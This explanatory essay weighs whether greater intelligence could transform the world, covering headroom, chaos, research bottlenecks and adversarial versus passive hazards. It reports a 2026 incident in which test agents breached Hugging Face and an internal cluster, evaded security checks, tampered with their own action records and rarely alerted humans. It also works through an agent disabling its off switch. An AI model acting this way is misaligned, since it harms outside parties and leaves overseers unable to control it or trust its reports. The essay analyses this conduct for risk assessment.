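Beating an institution is harder still, because institutions such as financial markets combine the knowledge of many people. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system only matched the market, and according to its explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based sources. Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.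 Before a cut in September 2025, for instance, they were certain it would happen, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. Their advantage there was very small, because a 92 per cent forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, and a perfect score is 0.

Some people who use AI have made money from prediction markets. The Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch increased a $100,000 portfolio by 6 per cent between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One of the developers behind another AI forecaster, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Exceptional gains like this are more likely to be reported than losses. The developer's return was also the sixth-best in the market's history, so several other traders had done better, with or without AI.

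Other institutions are harder to match than a market because they do more than make judgements. The smallpox campaign needed people to supply vaccine, negotiate with governments and search villages. Forecasting better than D. A. Henderson would not have been enough to run it. None of the tests of mathematics, forecasting or persuasion covers that combination of work.

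## What limits how much extra intelligence can change the world?

Carlsmith's conclusion that more intelligent agents would have dramatic effects depends partly on how often those agents would face practical obstacles like those in the smallpox campaign. People already do some tasks about as well as anyone could. Other tasks require predictions that nobody can make, or have to wait for experiments, materials or permission.

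### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can force a draw, even against a perfect machine. Grace thinks forks have very little. Designers still improve them slightly, but she estimates that existing forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be.

Contests can leave much more room for extra intelligence to help, because the result depends on being better than the opponent. A chess player gains from extra skill for as long as the opponent still has a chance. But one side's gain is the other's loss, so equal improvements can cancel out. Grace imagines brilliant machine prosecutors facing equally brilliant machine defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. A struggle for power is partly a contest, so an agent could defeat people without being close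 to the best possible strategist.

Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious. AI Futures Project notes that people have repeatedly mistaken the current record for the limit. In 1980 an observer might have thought nobody could forecast better than professional pundits, and in 2010 that nobody could beat individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in AI as Normal Technology that the limit can move, because it depends on the available data. Better polls, for example, allow better election forecasts. But better polls require funding and voters who are willing to answer them.

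### How far ahead can anyone predict?

A task can also leave no room for improvement because it is too hard for anyone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits how accurate some kinds of prediction can be. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Every measurement contains some error, so a forecast eventually becomes useless even if the forecaster knows the laws of motion exactly.

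Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days:

*error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/2)*

Extending the useful forecast by ten days would then require initial measurements 2^5 = 32 times as precise. Extending it by twenty days would require measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and extending it by forty days would require them to be about a million times as precise.

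Pinball is even harder to predict. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. At that rate, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disk in 12 bounces, and a one-millimetre error does so in about two. Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre would therefore let someone predict only about ten more bounces.

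Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, reported that useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier. They ran a leading weather model repeatedly from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement error. This extra precision extended useful forecasts by up to five days, less than the 6.6 days expected from the two-day rule. Even with this precision, one 15-day run predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe for a date in January 2016 when most of the region was more than 5°C colder than normal.

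Further precision would probably add less, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as many as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the idea that weather can be forecast only about two weeks ahead. They searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, an AI weather model, its best forecasts throughout 2020. With these conditions, GraphCast kept some skill for 33 days. But they found the conditions by working backwards from weather that had already happened, which a forecaster cannot do. The same conditions reduced errors in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent, so part of the correction probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

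AI weather models may also be too stable to show the real limit of forecasting. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such models don't reproduce the explosive growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, fast motions. One of their models could reconstruct weather up to 6.5 days in the past from later weather, although friction and other losses should make that practically impossible. They also found that the version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Small errors grew more realistically in the version with one-hour steps, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

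These findings should make sceptics cautious too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records would take about 10^30 years of data, but current models are trained on about 40 years. These models predict large weather systems well without tracking every small disturbance, so a limit on tracking a system in detail may not limit the forecasts people want.

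Chaos may also protect people from very precise manipulation. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaotic activity in neurons typically becomes unpredictable in less than a second. If so, no agent could plan to take over the world by making one odd remark and foreseeing everything that followed. But people are still predictable in many ordinary ways. A salesman, for example, can persuade a customer without simulating the customer's brain.

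According to AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, and that people advised by specialised AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

A forum post, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that the argument from chaos would also prove that humans cannot plan. Humans plan successfully despite the same chaos, so chaos doesn't show that they have already found most of the world's useful regularities. The post also points out that an agent can often control a system it cannot predict. For example, nobody can predict the position of a freely swinging double pendulum for long, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright.

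Agents can also find ways to do without the prediction. One commenter in a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post *superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that people cope with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A farmer who cannot forecast frost can build a greenhouse. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can still reach it.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, since a small push may have a large effect. Researchers have shown this with the Lorenz model, three equations that describe a simplified flow of heated fluid. Its state normally jumps between two regions at irregular intervals. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a method that keeps it in one region by making repeated forecasts and applying a tiny push whenever any of them shows a jump. In *Partial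 control of chaos* (2018), corrections of at most 0.055 kept a version of the model from settling into a steady flow, despite random disturbances of up to 0.080.

The atmosphere has far more variables than these equations. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) suggests that cloud seeding might supply the pushes needed to weaken storms, but its experiments use another simple model. A real controller would need instruments and machinery in many places, and it would have to keep using them because new errors would soon undo its work. In the same forum discussion, another commenter adds that other agents can correct for a push, which a fluid cannot do. An agent that controls a system this way therefore needs continued access to it, which people may be able to cut off.

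### Waiting for experiments and permission

Much of the time it takes to develop a technology goes to work other than thinking. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Earlier research had made that speed possible. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later. An infinitely intelligent designer who began on the same day would have saved less than 1 per cent of that time, because the company still had to make the vaccine, give it to volunteers and wait to see who fell ill.

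A standard formula gives the effect of faster thinking on a whole project. If thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then:

*overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)*

If thinking takes 60 per cent of a project's time, making the thinking ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even infinitely fast thinking would speed it up by a factor of only 2.5, because the other 40 per cent of the work would take as long as before.

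| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Grace describes a world with little headroom, in which science has a brief golden age. After that, progress stays very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

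However, the formula assumes that better thinking doesn't change the rest of the project. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies test about ten for each success. If an agent chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, companies would need to test only about two for each success. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same laboratories and volunteers could produce five times as many useful drugs.

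Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine would add. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks the same about intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He thinks the limits on the returns to intelligence include the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos, human institutions and physical law. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help them much unless it helped them build a larger accelerator sooner.

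Amodei expects that greater intelligence will help get around some of these bottlenecks over time. Researchers might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or better ways to run clinical trials. He predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, such a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take at most a tenth of the time the work takes now.

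Amodei supports his optimism with the history of CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system that biologists later turned into a gene-editing tool. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. A more intelligent observer might have seen the possibility earlier. But biologists needed experiments to show that the system protects bacteria against viruses, which they first did in 2007. Amodei also sells AI systems, so his forecast of their benefits needs independent support.

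### Do ideas become harder to find?

Research may bring diminishing returns even when thinking is the only thing that limits its speed. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in several fields by dividing progress by the number of researchers producing it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by wages. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by half about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

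The philosopher David Thorstad used this evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to argue against the idea that AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpassed humans. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better systems may still make slower progress. He adds that one essential step that is hard to improve can hold back the whole process, and that exponential growth in computing has often brought only steady gains in performance. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts, for example, have improved along a roughly straight line, which they think reflects exponentially more computing applied to an exponentially harder problem.

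Progress can keep its pace despite diminishing returns if research effort grows fast enough. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling in transistors therefore raised the effort needed for the next by about 14 per cent. If the chips themselves did the research, and each doubling increased their research effort by more than 14 per cent, progress would speed up.

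Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy suggest the opposite. By their estimates, doubling productivity makes further growth more than eight times as hard. It is unclear which figure better fits AI research. AI developers also need chips and experiments as well as ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the problem into links in a feedback loop and estimates an elasticity for each, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities together shows how much further improvement each pass round the loop produces, relative to the one before. Suppose the product is 0.7 and AI systems improve by 10 per cent. They would then help bring about further improvements of 7 per cent, 4.9 per cent and so on, for a total of about 33 per cent including the first 10. If the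 product were 1.1, each improvement would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI systems might improve at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. If so, even a strong loop inside AI companies could have limited effects elsewhere.

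It may be hard to tell when AI self-improvement crosses the threshold at which improvements begin to amplify one another. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid without it. Recent gains, however fast, are therefore weak evidence that AI is already driving its own development. Once researchers can produce ideas very quickly, the time needed to develop each new system limits how fast the self-improvement loop can run, and the acceleration can eventually end as further improvements get harder.

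Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against unlimited acceleration, but rapid improvement could still produce systems far more capable than people before it ended. In the model, how far it would go depends on how quickly research becomes harder.

### From more code to more software

Outside AI research too, speeding up one stage of work may increase the final output by much less. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast, but coding takes up only 30 per cent of the time needed to produce software. Each project would still take 80 per cent as long, because deciding what to build, reviewing and testing would be no faster, so programmers could release only 25 per cent more software. Downloads might rise even less, since users have only so much time for new software.

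Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays like this to be normal. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the route from an AI method to its effects into four stages: developers improve a model's capabilities, companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Progress at one stage does not remove the delays at the next. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

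Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project quotes their survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

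The AI Futures Project replies that the argument for slow adoption is based on the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by a hospital. It thinks early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces will matter most. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay AI research.

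Both sides have evidence, but they are measuring different things. Individuals can start using a chatbot within minutes, and the 2024 figure for working hours is too old to describe current use. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, and hospitals have been much slower to let AI systems make decisions on their own. The reply is more convincing about AI research than about medicine or transport.

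Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. AI Futures Project answers that AI systems may learn to get more from less data, and that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. Those conversations could teach a system a lot about what people want and believe, but they are a poor substitute for a trial of a new drug, because the people in them haven't taken it.

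### Which limits could an agent remove?

Some of these limits come from physics or biology, and others from decisions that people could change.

| Limit | Kind | What a capable agent might do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light and energy needed for computing | Physical | Design more efficient computers | The limits themselves |
| Chaos | Physical | Steer the system, or prepare for many outcomes | Detailed long-range forecasts would still fail |
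| Slow biological processes | Physical | Choose better experiments and run more at once | Some waiting |
| Missing data and materials | Physical and social | Design instruments, mines and factories | Time and money to build them |
| Laws and safety rules | Social | Persuade people to change them, or break them | Enforcement |
| Other people's consent | Social | Offer something in return, deceive people, or replace them with machines | People's power to refuse, where the agent still needs them |

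People can sometimes relax a social limit quickly. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in less than a year partly because companies overlapped testing stages that usually follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Trials could have gone even faster if researchers had deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, but many people thought that was wrong.

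Social limits also do less to slow an agent that ignores them. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to companies that need customers, licences and trust. An agent willing to steal, deceive or do damage might need none of these, at least for some goals. The Covid-19 vaccine had to wait for trials and approval, but the virus spread without either and reached most of the world within about three months.

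## How does losing control of an agent differ from a nuclear meltdown or a plane crash?

Carlsmith thinks losing control of a capable agent differs from an ordinary accident because the agent might foresee and resist attempts to contain it. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, he writes, the damage "remains passive". Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread or to stay where it is. Even the coronavirus, which spread on its own, could not foresee a vaccine or do anything to stop people from making one. An agent that wanted power would be trying to defeat the people containing it, and might be more intelligent than they were.

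An adversarial hazard chooses its actions in response to efforts to stop it, whereas a passive hazard does not act to keep itself going or to defeat those who contain it. Carlsmith accepts that an AI system could do a lot of harm without seeking power. But such a system could do only as much harm as its existing power allowed, and it would not try to keep that power when people intervened. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

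### What limited the damage at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed one of the four reactors at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The wreckage burned and released radioactive material for about ten days. Helicopter crews dropped some 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead and other materials on it, and by November workers had enclosed the ruin in steel and concrete. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the area that year and more than 200,000 others later.

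Two workers died within hours of the Chernobyl accident, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the following months. The UN's scientific committee on radiation counted nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers by 2015 among people in the worst affected regions who had been under 18 at the time. It attributed about a quarter of them to the accident, which had contaminated milk with radioactive iodine. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. Estimates that include the rest of Europe are several times higher, but even that increase would be very hard to detect among all other cancers.

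The reactor held a fixed amount of fuel, and the explosion ended the chain reaction by breaking up the core. The material that escaped has been decaying ever since, at a rate nobody can change:

*share left after time t = (1/2)^(t/h)*

Here *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for half the material to decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so less than a thousandth of it was left after three months. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so about 40 per cent of it remains 40 years after the accident, and about a thousandth will remain 300 years after it.

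Caesium from Chernobyl can still move. Forest fires near the plant lifted some of it back into the air in 2020. Rain had washed it onto hill pastures in Britain, where the government restricted the sale of some sheep until 2012. But none of this movement is a response to the clean-up. If workers remove the topsoil from one field, the caesium in the next field does not sink deeper as a result, so the same method works again.

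### Why the Comet's failure stayed fixed

In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash. Flights resumed in March, but the engineers had missed the cause, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

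Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Changes in pressure had weakened the metal until cracks spread from openings in the skin. De Havilland gave later Comets a thicker skin and redesigned the openings, and manufacturers began to test whole airframes for this kind of fatigue.

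The test worked because metal fails the same way in a tank as in the air. An agent that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Agents can also study a repair and look for a way round it. After hijackers seized four airliners in September 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors. Terrorists turned to other methods, and within a few months a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a strengthened door to lock the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

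### Defending against a storm and an attacker

An example shows why the two kinds of hazard need different defences. A defender can protect only one of two sites, A and B, and an unprotected site loses 100 if something strikes it. A storm will strike A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Protecting A leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while protecting B leaves 90, so the defender should protect A.

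If the defender protects site A, an attacker who sees this will strike site B and cause a loss of 100. Moving the protection to B would only send the attacker to A. The defender does better by tossing a coin and keeping the result secret. The attacker then has an even chance of striking the protected site, which reduces the expected loss to 50.

| Defender's choice | Expected loss from the storm | Expected loss from the attacker |
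|---|---|---|
| Protect A, in plain view | 10 | 100 |
| Protect B, in plain view | 90 | 100 |
| Toss a coin and hide the result | 50 | 50 |

Tossing a coin is a poor defence against the storm because it ignores the useful fact that storms usually strike A. Against the attacker, what matters is how much each site is worth. If B would lose only 50, the defender should protect A with the probability *q* that makes both targets equally attractive:

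*100(1 − q) = 50q*

This gives *q* = 2/3, and an expected loss of about 33 whichever site the attacker chooses.

Boaz Golany and colleagues studied this difference in *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not* (2009). They recommend protecting against chance events by spending money wherever it most reduces the expected damage. A strategic opponent is likely to choose the sites that have most to lose, so against one they recommend reducing the potential damage at those sites.

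### Fires, toads, bacteria and computer worms

Many hazards fall between passive ones like caesium and strategic ones like a terrorist. A forest fire keeps itself going by drying and heating the wood ahead of it. Sparks may cross a firebreak, but the fire does not search for the narrowest place to cross.

Invasive species reproduce, and they can also evolve. People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane. In 2006 Benjamin Phillips and colleagues reported that the toads were advancing by more than 50 kilometres a year, up from about 10 in the early decades. The toads at the front had longer legs, because the fastest toads reached new ground first and bred with one another there. This made the invasion harder to stop, although the toads were not reacting to anyone's attempts to stop it.

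Bacteria come closer to being adversaries, because the strains that survive a drug go on to multiply. Doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin in 1959, and by 1961 researchers in Britain had reported resistant bacteria. But natural selection doesn't favour resistance to a drug until bacteria are exposed to it, so doctors can often prevent resistance by using several drugs at once. If one bacterium in 10^8 resists the first of two drugs, one in 10^8 resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, then only about one in 10^16 resists both, and a patient is unlikely to carry that many bacteria.

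Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy than contamination, but thinks they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. The computer worm Conficker, which spread to millions of machines from late 2008, shows what difference agency makes. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, so defenders worked out the addresses and registered them first. The worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 a day. Only the creators had adapted to the defenders. After they stopped updating the worm, it survived on many machines for years without responding to anything defenders did.

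### Why a goal might make an agent resist correction

Conficker's creators wanted to keep control of the machines. An AI system might resist people only because power would help it finish a task, like the system whose sole objective was to cure a disease. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system could also have a reason to protect the goal itself, because it will no longer pursue its present goal if people change it.

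Suppose that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a task if nobody interferes, but a 30 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. It could disable the off switch, but with probability *d* people would catch it and shut it down for certain. Its chance of success would then be:

*0.9 × (1 − d)*

This is greater than 0.63 if *d* is less than 0.3. An agent that cared only about the task would therefore resist whenever people were less likely to catch it than to switch it off. An agent that became better at hiding its actions would have more reason to resist, even if its goal stayed the same.

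The agent must also understand its situation, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware agent can predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses these predictions in its plans. Without that understanding, it could have a reason to seek power and never discover it.

### What the theorems leave out

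Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe to get as much total value as it can. The agent will drain a region it does not care about if it can use the resources better elsewhere.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach by considering all the objectives an agent might have. An agent at a fork in a road illustrates their basic idea. If it goes left, it is switched off. If it goes right, it can choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will go right three times out of four. In this sense, most objectives favour staying switched on and keeping options open.

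Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that establishing that power would be useful for many goals is far from establishing that many agents will pursue it. An agent could also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses its own. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

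The off-switch example can include scruples like these. Suppose the agent considers disobeying people as bad as losing a third of the value of finishing the task. Disabling the switch can raise its chance of success by at most 0.27, which is less than a third, so the agent will leave the switch alone even if nobody could catch it.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Designers do not choose objectives at random, so counting the possible objectives does not show which ones they will build. Finding one way an agent could threaten humanity is not enough either, since there may be a simple technical fix. He also finds it odd to model an agent as wise enough to overpower everyone but too foolish to see reasons against doing so.

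Thorstad's objections are convincing against the theorems, which do not show that catastrophe is likely. They are weaker against the informal argument, because an agent could understand why people object to its actions and still not care. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but a system that can state a judgement may not act on it. In July 2026 several hundred AI agents had the opportunity to act on such judgements.

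### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Each agent was a separate run of a model, which OpenAI intended to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and they eventually broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

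Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks to others. The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster before the company traced the activity on 20 July.

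METR found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They could already produce the secret codes they needed to submit, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would reject any code they hadn't obtained by the intended method. Early accounts gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had gone to Hugging Face for solutions that would help them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

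METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. The researchers did not check the labels in detail, but the agents' messages also support the finding about the scorer. The agents were mistaken about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

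### Did the agents want to finish a task or gain power?

Credentials and control of other people's computers are useful for many purposes, so the agents were acquiring power in Carlsmith's sense. OpenAI says some stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began pursuing access and information that could help the whole group. The agents also responded to obstacles. METR found that they often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, and it found evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. The tampering the researchers saw was small in scale and seemed aimed at the scorer.

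The agents showed little sign of wanting power for its own sake or control over people. Some risked ending their own runs in experiments that could help only other agents, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. The attack largely subsided after many runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

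The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents will seek power to finish a task than that they will seek unlimited power. It supports the informal argument for power-seeking, but breaking into a company is far short of disempowering humanity. METR did not examine the agents' activity after 13 July and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, so it could have missed some behaviour.

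The incident also shows that moral understanding may achieve little by itself. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first gave up the idea. But of the 533 agents METR followed, all active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR found no case in which an agent alerted a human, and at most six in which one considered it.

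These agents were working under unusual conditions. OpenAI later found that they were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the test with the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT. This is the company's own measurement, and an agent might find a way around these safeguards too. Still, the result suggests that how likely an agent is to break rules depends heavily on choices its developers can change.

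### Accidents with people in them

The agents' behaviour was only part of what went wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI says that one team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this discovery was and allowed testing to resume. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

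Organisations make passive hazards worse in much the same way. Soviet officials knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods in a reactor of Chernobyl's type could briefly increase its power, but they did not properly warn the operators. After the explosion, they waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and did not promptly stop children from drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. The iodine was a passive hazard, but officials could hide information about it. A real accident may therefore combine a passive hazard with people who have reasons to resist correction.

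Agents can also be easier to deal with than storms, because people can deter them or bargain with them. Suppose the attacker in the two-site example would gain 10 from a strike but face a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 60. The expected penalty of 12 exceeds the gain, so a rational attacker would not strike, and the defender would lose nothing even with both sites unprotected. But deterrence requires an agent to care about something people can take away, and bargaining requires each side to trust the other to keep its word. An agent that expected to win easily would also have less reason to bargain.

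Adversarial hazards are not always larger than other hazards. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 228,000 people, while the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. An adversary is dangerous partly because past losses are a poor guide to what it will do next, but the harm it can do still depends on its abilities and on practical limits such as time and materials.

A catastrophe may happen without any agent wanting it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but a different judgement could have contributed to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. People could also supply the goals and plans that an AI system lacks. A program that could only design pathogens would never seek power, but a group that wanted to kill millions of people could use it to do so.

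Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice and correct a passive problem is also too hopeful in some cases. Governments have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The gas cannot act to prevent a correction, but people who benefit from fossil fuels have often resisted limits on their use. People have a better chance of correcting their mistakes when a hazard is passive, but they still have to agree to do it.

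### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents involving otherwise harmless uses of AI. They think the more common comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading except for military AI, which they leave aside. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. A country with unsafe power stations suffers much of the harm itself, and public opposition in many countries held the industry back. If AI accidents also harm mainly the places that adopt AI carelessly, governments will have reason to regulate AI even without a worldwide agreement.

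They also doubt that a system that took its goals dangerously literally would get far enough to cause a catastrophe, because companies would try it on less important work first and it would fail there. This is reasonable for systems that behave the same way wherever people use them. It is less reassuring if a system can recognise a test, and the agents in July spent a great deal of effort working out how OpenAI would score them.

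The incident supports part of the comparison with nuclear power. Some of the harm fell on OpenAI, which paused some of its training and moved staff to work on security. But the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had decided to put the main model involved to practical use, so careful adoption by customers could not have prevented it.

Much of the harm also fell on another company, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were involved. Nuclear accidents are not always local either. Two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a radiation alarm went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, before the Soviet government had announced anything.
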